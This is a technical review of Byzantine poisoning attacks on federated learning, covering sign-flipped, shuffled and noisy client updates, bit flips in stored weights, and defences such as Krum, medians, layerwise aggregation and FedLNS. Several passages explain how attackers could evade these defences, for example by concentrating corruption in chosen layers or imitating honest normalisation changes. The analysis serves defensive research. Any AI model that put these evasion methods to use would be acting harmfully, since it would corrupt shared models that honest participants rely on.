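The filter $K$ below detects horizontal edges with a bright area above a dark one. $K'$ contains the same nine weights in a different order:

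$$K = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&1\\0&0&0\\-1&-2&-1\end{pmatrix} \qquad K' = \begin{pmatrix}0&-1&2\\1&-2&0\\-1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For an image patch whose rows have brightness 8, 8 and 2, the response of $K$ is $4 \times 8 - 4 \times 2 = 24$. The table also includes a patch with a vertical edge, whose columns have brightness 2, 2 and 8, and a patch with brightness 8 throughout.

| Filter | Horizontal edge | Vertical edge | Even brightness |
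|---|---|---|---|
| $K$ | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| $-K$ | −24 | 0 | 0 |
| $K'$ | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| $K$ with the top 2 changed to −2 | −8 | −8 | −32 |

The negated filter still detects horizontal edges, but with the wrong sign. After a ReLU it misses this edge and responds to edges that are dark above and bright below. The reordered filter misses the horizontal edge and responds to a vertical one, which $K$ does not. Changing a single sign means the weights no longer add up to zero, so the filter responds strongly to uniform brightness.

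A federated attacker normally corrupts one round's change to a filter, which is much smaller than the filter itself. Suppose honest training would strengthen $K$ by 1% in a round, raising its response to the horizontal edge from 24 to 24.24. If 5 of 20 clients flip their updates and the server takes the mean, the response rises to 24.12. If those 5 clients instead all apply the shuffle that turns $K$ into $K'$ to their updates, the response rises to 24.18, and the filter gains a response of 0.045 to the vertical edge.

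The damage builds up only if it points the same way every round. After 100 such rounds with the same permutation, the filter would be $1.75K + 0.25K'$, with responses of 42 to the horizontal edge and 4.5 to the vertical one. Honest training would have produced 48 and 0, and flips 36 and 0. In this example, flips slow the learning of the right feature more than shuffles do, but shuffles also make the filter respond to a wrong one.

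### Damage to stored weights

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, studied an attacker who can write to the memory that holds a fully trained model and reverses the signs of a few weights. Two well-chosen flips cut the accuracy of ResNet-50, a large image classifier, by 99.8% on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

Random flips did far less damage. Of 48 ImageNet classifiers, many kept their accuracy after as many as 100,000 random flips. The damage depended heavily on which layer was hit. In the small classifier ShuffleNetV2, one flip chosen from the first ten layers cut accuracy by 93.9%, while one chosen from the last ten cut it by 0.01%.

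Galil and colleagues also found that a second flip in the same filter often undoes part of the damage. If the weights $w_i$ and $w_j$ change sign, the response to a patch changes by

$$\Delta y = -2\,(w_i x_i + w_j x_j).$$

Neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, so the two terms partly cancel when the weights have opposite signs. In the example, also changing the bottom −2 to 2 returns the response to even brightness from −32 to 0. Reversing the signs of all nine weights keeps that response at 0 too, so in this respect a fully negated filter is less disruptive than a filter with one wrong sign.

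None of this evidence measures the effect of a plain sign flip in federated learning. Reversing a stored weight $w$ changes it by $-2w$, while a round of training usually changes it by a small fraction of $w$. With an undefended mean over 20 clients, a single client would have to send $-40w$ in that entry to reverse the weight in one round. That would be a very large scaling attack on one coordinate, and a median would ignore it.

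The early-layer results show that some stored filters matter far more than most weights, but networks without filters can also have such weak points. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model with no convolutional filters, two flips reduced accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 78% to 0%.

### Two reasons to expect extra sensitivity

Convolution reuses each weight at many positions. An error of size $\delta$ in one filter weight changes the output by $\delta x$ at every position where that weight multiplies a pixel of brightness $x$, while the same error in a dense layer changes only one output. The error may therefore do more harm in a filter, although later layers may average some of it away.

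The other argument is that damage to early convolutional layers may be hard to detect with a distance over the whole vector, because those layers hold very few of the network's parameters. The small network for handwritten digits used in *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates both points. The last column is calculated from the layer sizes, for 28×28 images and 3×3 filters without padding.

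| Layer | Weights and biases | Share of total | Uses of each weight per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 320 | 0.03% | 676 |
| Second convolutional | 18,496 | 1.5% | 576 |
| First dense | 1,179,776 | 98.3% | 1 |
| Second dense | 1,290 | 0.1% | 1 |

Suppose for a moment that signal and noise are spread evenly over all entries. The first layer then holds about 1/3,750 of each. If 5 of 20 clients flip only this layer and send honest values everywhere else, their expected Krum score is

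$$26 + \frac{36\rho}{3750} \approx 26 + 0.01\rho,$$

compared with 26 for an honest update and $26 + 36\rho$ for a complete flip. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, Krum would reject a complete flip without difficulty, but a flip confined to the first layer would add less than 1 to the score. Krum would pick such an update about a quarter of the time, so on average the first layer would keep only half its signal, as it would under the undefended mean.

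This argument doesn't apply to a typical perceptron. A perceptron with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and 10 outputs has 98.7% of its parameters in the first layer, so damage to that layer makes up most of the distance.

### Gradient norms layer by layer

The detection argument's weak point is its assumption that signal is spread evenly. Flipping an entry's sign increases the squared distance in proportion to the entry's squared size, so the effect of flipping a layer depends on its share of the update's squared length, which can differ greatly from its share of the parameters. Filter weights tend to have large gradients because each gradient sums contributions from every position where the network uses the weight.

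Varma and colleagues measured this for two blocks of their network, in a federation of ten workers with 1,000 random digit images each. Without an attack, the gradients of the 32 biases in the first convolutional layer had about the same norm as those of the 1,179,648 weights in the first dense layer until around round 150, and a larger norm after that. For the norms to be equal, a typical bias entry must be

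$$\sqrt{1{,}179{,}648/32} = 192$$

times as large as a typical dense entry. Flipping those 32 biases would then change the distance as much as flipping the entire block of dense weights. So in this network, for these biases at least, a low parameter count would not hide a flip.

Parameter count is a better guide to an early layer's share of the update's squared length when clients train locally with Adam, because this optimiser gives each parameter steps of roughly similar size whatever the size of its gradient. Whether Krum can detect damage to early layers therefore depends partly on the clients' optimiser, so studies of this question should report it.

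In the attacked run, two of the ten workers sent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 200 in every entry. The bias norms in the first convolutional layer exceeded the dense norms earlier in training and varied much more from round to round. Varma and colleagues conclude that layers whose norms already vary most are the most vulnerable, and that attacks exploit this.

The measurement probably reflects the aftermath of the attack more than the attack itself. The noise has the same size in every entry, so the dense block of each attacker's noise has 192 times the norm of the bias block, or about 217,000. If the bias norms still came out larger, the honest clients' bias gradients must have grown to at least that size. The noise probably ruined the model, which then produced enormous honest gradients, especially in the early layers.

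The LEGATO aggregation rule smooths the gradients of unstable layers. The server keeps the last ten rounds of gradients and measures how much each layer's norm varies over them. It then replaces each worker's current gradient with a mixture of that gradient and the worker's past average, relying more on the past average in layers that vary more. With 4 of 25 workers sending noise of standard deviation 20, the rule treated later layers as generally more stable than earlier ones, and weights as more stable than biases. The first convolutional layer was less stable than the second despite having far fewer parameters, so size alone does not explain the ranking.

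LEGATO should not help against flips. Flipping an update leaves every layer's norm unchanged, so the server would mix gradients in the same proportions. A client that flips every round also has a flipped history, and with a steady gradient the result is still $(1-2b)g$ for a Byzantine fraction $b$. LEGATO withstood an inner product manipulation attack by 11 of 25 workers, but so did plain averaging. The attackers sent only 0.001 times the reversed honest average, which leaves the mean with about 56% of its signal.

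The study doesn't compare its network with a perceptron either. It found that plain averaging lost accuracy under noise when the network had eight convolutional layers instead of two, but that change also altered the network's depth and number of parameters.

### Attacks that choose their parameters

Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2024), in *Aggressive, Imperceptible, or Both*, tested more directly whether position matters. Their attack is a version of ALIE with a larger disturbance in a few entries. They choose these entries with a pruning method, which looks for the weights whose removal would harm the network most.

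The main experiments used ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 5 attackers among 25 clients and IID data. Multi-Krum's accuracy was 89% without an attack. It fell to 16% when the attackers applied the larger disturbances to the chosen 0.5% of parameters, but only to 81% when they placed the same number at random. Centred clipping's accuracy was also much lower with chosen positions (40%) than with random ones (79%). Choosing the positions made no clear difference for the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median.

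Position can therefore matter a great deal, but the study doesn't show that early filters are the ones that matter. Without a limit on each layer, the pruning method selected the highest share of parameters in the final dense layer. Limiting that share usually made the attack more effective, because that layer's large weights and high variance made the disturbance easier to detect.

Özfatura and colleagues then repeated the comparison on two smaller networks: a convolutional network with 431,000 parameters, trained on clothing images, and a perceptron with 80,000, trained on handwritten digits. Both were easier to damage than ResNet-20. On the perceptron, the attack defeated nearly every defence, with centred clipping on IID data as the main exception. This is the clearest evidence against the view that networks are vulnerable to such attacks because of convolution.

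The three networks also differ in dataset, size and depth, so the experiment can't rank convolutional networks against perceptrons. Özfatura and colleagues attribute the weakness of the two smaller networks to their size, and chose ResNet-20 for the main comparison partly because attackers could too easily stop the smaller ones from learning.

Plain sign flips did much less damage to ResNet-20 in the same study. With IID data, they lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 7.7 percentage points under the standard robust rules. Clients in these experiments sent momentum, which makes flips easier to reject, and the published comparison omits the undefended mean. Even so, a convolutional network can clearly tolerate a minority of sign-flipping clients when the server uses one of these rules.

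### Aggregating one layer at a time

If one large layer dominates the distance between updates, the server can compare each layer separately. It applies Krum to the clients' versions of the first layer, then the second, and so on, and joins the selected layers into one update. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) tested this with Krum, GeoMed and a rule they call Bulyan. GeoMed selects the client update with the smallest sum of squared distances to the others. Bulyan, in their version, averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores.

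They tested a second change. The server shortens any update longer than the median length, then compares updates by cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) instead of the Euclidean distance used in the original rules.

One of their networks has about 600 parameters in its first convolutional layer and 1.6 million in its first dense layer. They used the pre-trained convolutional network EfficientNet-B0 for CIFAR-10 and for CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs that the model classifies as smiling or not smiling. In the non-IID version of CelebA, each client holds the photographs of one person. The attackers trained on random labels and sometimes amplified the result. The table shows average accuracy in percent over the last ten rounds.

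| Rule and data | Attack | Original rule | Layer by layer | Cosine and clipping | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum, CIFAR-10 | no | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 87.1 |
| Krum, CelebA non-IID | no | 72.4 | 71.2 | 87.0 | 88.5 |
| Krum, CelebA non-IID | yes | 72.3 | 84.1 | 85.7 | 88.7 |
| GeoMed, CelebA non-IID | yes | 87.6 | 80.5 | 85.8 | 89.7 |
| Bulyan, CelebA non-IID | yes | 82.9 | 75.7 | 90.4 | 89.9 |
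| Bulyan, CIFAR-10 | yes | 82.6 | 82.7 | 94.6 | 94.3 |

The combined method beats the original rule in every row. The largest gain, about 16 points, is for Krum on CelebA without an attack, but most of it came from cosine distance and clipping, since the layerwise version alone scored slightly below ordinary Krum. On CelebA under attack, the layerwise change alone lowered the scores of GeoMed and Bulyan by about 7 points each.

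If unequal layer sizes were the main problem, handling layers separately should have helped most in the small network, which has 1.6 million parameters in one layer. In that network too, cosine distance with clipping usually helped more. García-Márquez and colleagues suggest that the large dense layer remains difficult to compare even on its own. They never tested clipping alone, so their results can't separate its effect from that of cosine distance. Clipping may account for much of the gain, because cosine and Euclidean distance give the same ranking for vectors of equal length.

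In many cases, the attack hardly changed accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ordinary Krum reached 84.4% without the attack and 83.6% with it. The experiment therefore mostly measures how much accuracy the aggregation rules lose even without an attack. It did not test sign flips or shuffles.

### Does the guarantee improve?

García-Márquez and colleagues prove that a rule with a Krum-style guarantee still has such a guarantee when the server applies it to each layer separately. They also argue that the guarantee gets stronger, because Krum's bound on the angle between its output and the true gradient grows with the square root of the number of entries, and a layer has fewer entries than the whole network.

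That argument leaves out the fact that a layer's gradient is also shorter than the full gradient. Let $S_l$ be the squared length of the average honest update in layer $l$, and $V_l$ the noise in that layer. The ratio for the whole vector is

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_l S_l}{\sum_l V_l} = \sum_l \frac{V_l}{V}\,\rho_l, \qquad \rho_l = \frac{S_l}{V_l},$$

which is a weighted average of the layers' ratios. At least one layer must therefore have a ratio no higher than $\rho$. Since the published bound takes the worst angle of any layer, it can't be tighter than the bound for the whole vector.

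A different calculation supports part of the claim. Krum guarantees that the inner product of its expected output with $g$ is at least $S - \sqrt{cVS}$, where $S = \lVert g\rVert^2$ and $c$ depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers. Adding up the separate guarantees for the layers gives $S - \sqrt c\sum_l\sqrt{V_lS_l}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\sum_l\sqrt{V_lS_l}$ is at most $\sqrt{VS}$, so the guarantee for the complete update is at least as strong as the first bound, though it still allows some layers to move in the wrong direction.

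### What separate layers cost

The same arithmetic points to drawbacks that the accuracy tests could not reveal. With 5 attackers among 20 clients, Krum accepts identical plain flips when the ratio is below about 0.22. If the whole vector has a ratio of 1, ordinary Krum rejects them, but a layerwise version would still accept them in any layer whose own ratio is below that threshold.

Whole-vector shuffles may cause more trouble. In the network of Varma and colleagues, such a shuffle would replace the 32 large bias entries of the first layer almost entirely with tiny values from the dense layer. The attackers' versions of this block would be close to zero, and therefore to one another, even if each attacker chose its own permutation. Krum applied to that block alone should select one of them whenever the block's ratio is below about 1.9, and training of the biases would stall. Ordinary Krum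 gives independent shuffles a worse score than honest updates, so the layerwise defence could introduce a weakness that the original rule does not have.

Layerwise Krum can also combine one client's first layer with another client's second layer. After long local training, hidden units in the two clients' models may no longer correspond, which is the problem that position-aware neurons address. This matters less when clients send single gradients, because every client computes its gradient on the same model.

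Comparing smaller pieces of updates can still help against attacks that concentrate on a few parameters. Özfatura and colleagues tested Krum combined with GAS, a defence that splits each update into pieces (1,000 for ResNet-20). Accuracy was 75% under the attack that reduced Multi-Krum to 16%. It dropped to 60% when the attackers limited how many of their chosen parameters were in the final layer, and to 10% under either form of the attack when the data was non-IID.

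### Normalisation and residual connections

Most modern convolutional networks contain two further components that could change how damage spreads. One is batch normalisation, which subtracts each channel's average over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. If a filter becomes ten times as large, the division cancels the change. Batch normalisation doesn't correct flipped signs or restore the order of shuffled weights, so a negated filter still produces a reversed map and a shuffled filter still detects the wrong feature. The division can even enlarge a weak map of that wrong feature to normal strength.

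The learned scales and shifts in batch normalisation are few, but they affect whole channels. García-Márquez and colleagues report that very large updates to the batch-normalisation layers can make EfficientNet-B0 useless, which is one reason they clip updates before using cosine distance. Many systems also let clients upload their running estimates of each channel's average and variance, which are not gradients. An attacker who corrupts these estimates could push a variance below zero, making the division used in normalisation meaningless. Experiments on such networks should therefore state whether the attack alters these estimates.

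Residual connections add a block's input $u$ to the output of its layers, so the block computes $u + F(u)$, and $u$ still gets through if the filters inside $F$ are damaged. But any error already in $u$ also gets through, and no residual connection bypasses the first convolutional layer. ResNet-50 has both residual connections and batch normalisation, yet flipping two weights was enough to destroy it. These components may soften the small errors of a single round, but they do not protect against large errors in critical weights.

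The small convolutional network had no batch normalisation and was less robust than ResNet-20, which fits the idea that normalisation helps. This is weak evidence, because the two networks differed in many other ways.

### Shuffles inside filters

The idea that convolutional networks are especially sensitive to shuffling remains a hypothesis, and the structure of images gives some reason to doubt it. Neighbouring pixels have similar brightness, so smooth patterns of weights produce stronger responses than irregular ones of the same norm. Shuffling a smooth pattern usually makes it irregular, which would weaken the response.

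The edge filter shows how large this effect could be. Suppose pixels have unit variance, and the correlation between two pixels is multiplied by 0.9 for each horizontal or vertical step between them. The response of a filter $k$ then has variance $k^\top\Sigma k$, where $\Sigma$ is the matrix of these correlations. The comparison below uses four disturbances, each with squared length 12.

| Disturbance | Variance of the response |
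|---|---|
| $K$, or its negative | 5.6 |
| $K'$ | 1.9 |
| Average over all orders of the nine weights | 2.2 |
| Independent random noise | 12 |

A shuffle within this filter would therefore disturb the output much less than a flip of the same length. Noise of that length would disturb it most, because its nine values rarely sum to zero, so it responds to overall brightness. Any shuffle of $K$ still sums to zero. Krum and the geometric median don't distinguish a shuffle from noise of the same length, but the two may affect the network very differently.

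This advantage disappears if the honest change to a filter doesn't sum to nearly zero. It also shrinks when the shuffle moves weights between input channels, or when neighbouring values in a deeper layer's maps are less alike than neighbouring pixels. An experiment could measure the effect by confining each attack to one layer, matching the length of the disturbance, and repeating the test on a perceptron trained on the same images. If equal disturbances reduced the convolutional network's accuracy more than the perceptron's, that would be direct evidence that the convolutional network is especially sensitive. Based on the example, noise should show this more clearly than a shuffle within filters.

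## Tests with realistic federations and other kinds of model

In most experiments so far, attackers control between 20% and 40% of the clients and take part in every round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, argue that research overstates the danger because neither assumption fits real deployments.

They describe a more practical federation of 100 consumer devices. The server picks 10 at random each round, and each trains for about five local epochs. Attackers control 1% to 10% of the devices. They can see one another's past updates but not those of honest clients, and they don't scale their updates. Devices also differ in data, computing power and connection, so some train for fewer epochs and some fail to upload in time.

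Only three of the 14 software platforms that Chen and colleagues list offer a Byzantine-robust rule such as Krum. Four of the nine industrial platforms support secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. The server then can't run Krum or the median in their ordinary form, because both need the separate updates.

The study's software includes sign-flipping and noise attacks, but the study leaves out their results as incomplete and reports only on backdoors. Every test used plain FedAvg, so the study doesn't compare aggregation rules. The backdoors became less reliable under practical conditions. On a set of hospital records, for example, one backdoor attack kept working while three others had much less success. These results are a poor guide to sign flips, because a flip only has to work against training, while a backdoor has to preserve a specific hidden behaviour.

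The rule against scaling also suits backdoors better than sign-flipping. Chen and colleagues exclude scaling because it visibly lowers accuracy, which would expose an attacker who wants to stay hidden. An attacker who flips signs usually wants accuracy to fall, so even if the operator notices and stops training, the attack has already worked.

Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that FedAvg is less vulnerable to poisoning than FedSGD because it converges faster. Li, Ngai and Voigt found FedAvg more vulnerable than FedSGD when malicious clients perform gradient ascent on the loss at every local step.

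### What random selection changes

Selecting clients at random doesn't change the average effect of flipped updates on the mean. If 10 of 100 clients flip their updates, the mean update still averages $0.8g$ over many rounds, the same as if every client took part. With one attacker it averages $0.98g$, so plain flips do little harm to an undefended server when attackers are a small share of the clients.

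But the number of attackers now varies from round to round. With 10 attackers among 100 clients and 10 places per round, a third of rounds contain no attacker. Plain flips reverse a round only if attackers fill more than five places, which happens about once in 30,000 rounds. With scaling, one attacker that multiplies its update by −10 outweighs nine honest clients and reverses the round by itself. By the threshold for scaled flips, training reverses on average once attackers make up more than 1/11 of the clients, or about 9%, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues call practical.

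Their own calculations overstate how hard attacks are. They calculate that an adversary must compromise 71 of the 100 clients to have a 99% chance of at least four attackers in a round (the exact number is 69 if clients are sampled without replacement), but a scaled flip needs fewer than four. They also put the chance of an attack lasting five rounds at 0.001%, which is the chance that the server selects one particular client five times running. With 10 attackers, the chance that at least one is present in each of five given rounds is about 13%.

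Robust rules raise a different problem, because the server must choose $f$ without knowing how many attackers are in the round. In the same federation, a round includes one attacker on average, but 26% of rounds include two or more. If the server sets $f = 3$, the most that Krum's original proof allows for 10 clients, fewer than 1% of rounds would include more attackers than that. However, most rounds include fewer than three attackers, and a trimmed mean with $f = 3$ would still average only four of the ten values for each entry.

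Defences that keep a history of each client also take longer to work when clients take part in only some rounds. Safeguard needed up to 150 gradients from each worker to identify the sign-flippers. If each client takes part in one round in ten, collecting 150 gradients from each takes about 1,500 rounds. Client momentum also works less well, because a client's previous gradient typically comes from a model about ten rounds old.

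### Loud and quiet flips among aircraft operators

Some federations are much smaller, so a single attacker makes up a large share of the participants. Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, simulated four aircraft operators who all take part in every round. Each holds sensor records from 50 simulated jet engines. Two operators have engines with one kind of fault, and the other two have engines with two kinds. The operators train a small one-dimensional convolutional network with 30,018 parameters to predict how many operating cycles an engine has left.

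The attacker trains honestly for two epochs, then multiplies its update by −10 or −2. The table shows the root mean square prediction error in cycles, averaged over five runs, so lower is better. With four clients, the median and the trimmed mean are the same rule because both average the two middle values.

| Clients and rule | No attack | One attacker, × −2 | One attacker, × −10 | Two attackers, × −10 |
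|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, mean | 16.6 | 73.6 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 4, median or trimmed mean | 16.7 | 25.3 | 25.8 | 84.0 |
| 4, Krum | 18.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 24.0 |
| 6, mean | 16.5 | 36.4 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| 6, trimmed mean | 16.7 | 19.4 | 19.5 | 84.0 |
| 6, median | 16.4 | 18.7 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
| 6, Krum | 18.4 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 20.6 |

Under the median and trimmed mean, the quiet flip does about as much damage as the loud one. With four clients, the loud flip's error is half a cycle higher, but the standard deviation between runs is about nine cycles. On a harder dataset with six operating conditions, the quiet flip's error is slightly higher, at 31.1 against 30.1. The theory predicts this similarity for values that already lie outside the honest range. The quiet flip's one advantage is that it would usually pass a length check like SignGuard's, which the loud one would fail.

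The mean's results are harder to explain. With one attacker in four, a factor of −10 should reverse the mean, and the error of 84.0 fits that. A factor of −2 should leave a mean of $g/4$, but the error still rises to 73.6. The uneven data may be the cause. The attacker is one of only two clients whose engines have the second kind of fault, so for anything the model learns from that fault alone, the mean combines one honest update with a reversed one of twice the length. With six clients, there are two honest updates to offset the reversed one, and the damage is smaller. But on the harder dataset the same attack on four clients gave an error of 44.4, so uneven data can't be the whole explanation.

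When two of the six clients were attackers, the trimmed mean again removed too few values. It dropped only one at each end and collapsed, while the median partly recovered.

Krum did best against two attackers, and Mitra and colleagues present it as the only rule they tested that withstands coordinated attackers. But their attackers coordinated very little. Each scaled its own update by −10, which put the two updates far apart. With four clients and $f = 1$, Krum scores each update by its distance to only one neighbour, as in *FedSECA*, so if the attackers had sent identical updates, Krum would have selected one of them every round.

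Krum scored the same under both scaling factors, probably because it rejected the attacker in every round. Its score was also the same when the attacker trained on reversed fault labels. Mitra and colleagues instead attribute the identical scores to scaling preserving direction, but Krum measures distance, which scaling does change. Krum's average of 23.8 comes from four runs near 19 and one near 41, where it apparently relied on a poorly fitted honest client.

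Operators who trained alone had an average error of 17.9. With four clients and one attacker, every defence had a higher average error, so joining a federation this small wasn't worthwhile under attack, even with a defence.

### Language models trained on random targets

The aircraft model is convolutional, like most of the networks in earlier experiments. In *FedLNS*, Li, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three small transformer language models, which have no convolutional filters. Their federation has 200 clients, and the server samples 20 of them per round.

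In their attack, a malicious client leaves its input text alone but replaces every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model should predict with a random one. It then trains normally and sends the result, without flipping the update's signs, shuffling it or adding noise.

This corruption has a natural limit that flips lack. Let $q$ be the distribution of the next token in honest text and $u$ a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. If a fraction $b$ of the training targets are random, the best prediction for the combined data is

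$$p = (1-b)\,q + b\,u.$$

If averaging reaches this solution, every token keeps at least $1-b$ of its honest probability, so perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss, rises by a factor of at most $1/(1-b)$, or 1.67 when 40% of clients are malicious. A client that flips its update keeps pushing the loss up, so it has no such resting point.

The table gives perplexity for the GPT-style model on Wikipedia text with IID data, where lower is better. FLAME filters updates by clustering, then clips them and adds noise. FedLNS is the study's own method.

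| Rule | No attack | 10% malicious | 20% malicious | 40% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1,243 | 1,303 | 1,374 | 1,591 |
| Norm clipping | 1,809 | 1,828 | 1,986 | 2,684 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1,485 | 1,441 | 1,453 | 1,751 |
| Trimmed mean | 1,242 | 1,326 | 1,411 | 1,689 |
| Multi-Krum | 1,242 | 1,275 | 1,320 | 1,450 |
| FLAME | 1,324 | 1,329 | 1,345 | 1,524 |
| FedLNS | 1,247 | 1,247 | 1,249 | 1,282 |

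With the mean, perplexity rises by 28% at the highest attacker share, well below the 67% limit. At a 10% share, the top of the range that Chen and colleagues consider practical, it rises by only 5%, and the undefended mean beats norm clipping, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME. Without an attack, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum match the mean because the experimenters set them to discard nothing, so this comparison doesn't measure how much their filtering would harm an honest federation.

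Random client selection probably weakened the defences when 40% of clients were attackers. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were configured for 8 attackers among the 20 sampled clients, which is the average number. With random sampling, more than 8 attackers are expected in 40% of rounds, and a majority of attackers in about 12%. When attackers are the majority, a rule that relies on the majority may favour their updates.

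FedLNS checks only the normalisation layers, which rescale and sometimes shift the signals inside a transformer. The server compares each client's changes to those layers with the latest recorded changes from all clients it has seen. When the clients in a round fall into two groups, it discards the group that deviates more. A flipping or shuffling client could evade this by sending honest values for the normalisation layers and corrupting the rest of its update. Li and colleagues exclude attackers who imitate honest normalisation changes from their threat model.

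We can't use these perplexities to rank language models against image classifiers, or random targets against flips. The study has no convolutional network, so it doesn't test whether convolution makes a model more sensitive. The models had also learned little. A model with a perplexity of 1,243 is about as uncertain as one choosing among 1,243 equally likely tokens. Large pre-trained models that clients only fine-tune might respond differently.

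### Corruption by accident

A client can also send a corrupted update without meaning to. Regatti and colleagues classify sign flips and Gaussian noise as "Local / Failure" attacks, since a failed worker might produce them without knowing anything about the other workers. They also object that filters throw away useful information in the gradients of failed workers. They give no example of a real fault.

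Client bugs could cause both sign flips and shuffles. A client that subtracts the old and new models in the wrong order sends an exact sign flip every round. If it also divides by the step size when the server doesn't expect it to, a step size of 0.01 makes its update 100 times too long. A client that lists its parameters in a different order from the server sends a fixed shuffle, which the theory suggests is worse than one redrawn each round.

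Accidental faults are easier for the server to detect than attacks, because a faulty client doesn't adapt to the defence. Its error is also probably the same every round, so a defence that uses past rounds should find it. The server could also ask each client to compute an update on a few shared examples, then compare the result with its own. This would immediately reveal a wrong sign or order in a faulty client's update, but a malicious client could pass the test by answering honestly.

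Accidental faults, however, could affect more than 10% of clients. A faulty software release could reach most of them, and the median and Krum would then treat the faulty updates as normal. Shared faults are also harder to detect by distance, because updates that clients reorder in the same wrong way are as close to one another as honest updates are. They are still far from the honest updates when the signal is strong.

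### What the simulations leave open

None of these studies documents a sign flip or a shuffle, deliberate or accidental, in a deployed federation. All their clients are simulated, so the studies don't show how often either happens. The 1% to 10% range that Chen and colleagues use is a judgement about what is within an attacker's means, not a measurement of compromised devices. Their list of platforms shows which rules the software offers, but operators may add their own checks or leave the available ones off.

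The results also depend on which training rounds researchers report. Mitra and colleagues give the error from the best of 50 rounds, and Li and colleagues use the checkpoint with the lowest test loss. Both make this choice using the same data on which they report the result. If an attack lets a model improve for a while and then ruins it, such a score hides most of the damage. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the average and variation over the last tenth of training instead, which is closer to what an operator would see. In practice, an operator can also stop training, return to an earlier model or exclude a client, but none of these simulations includes such responses.
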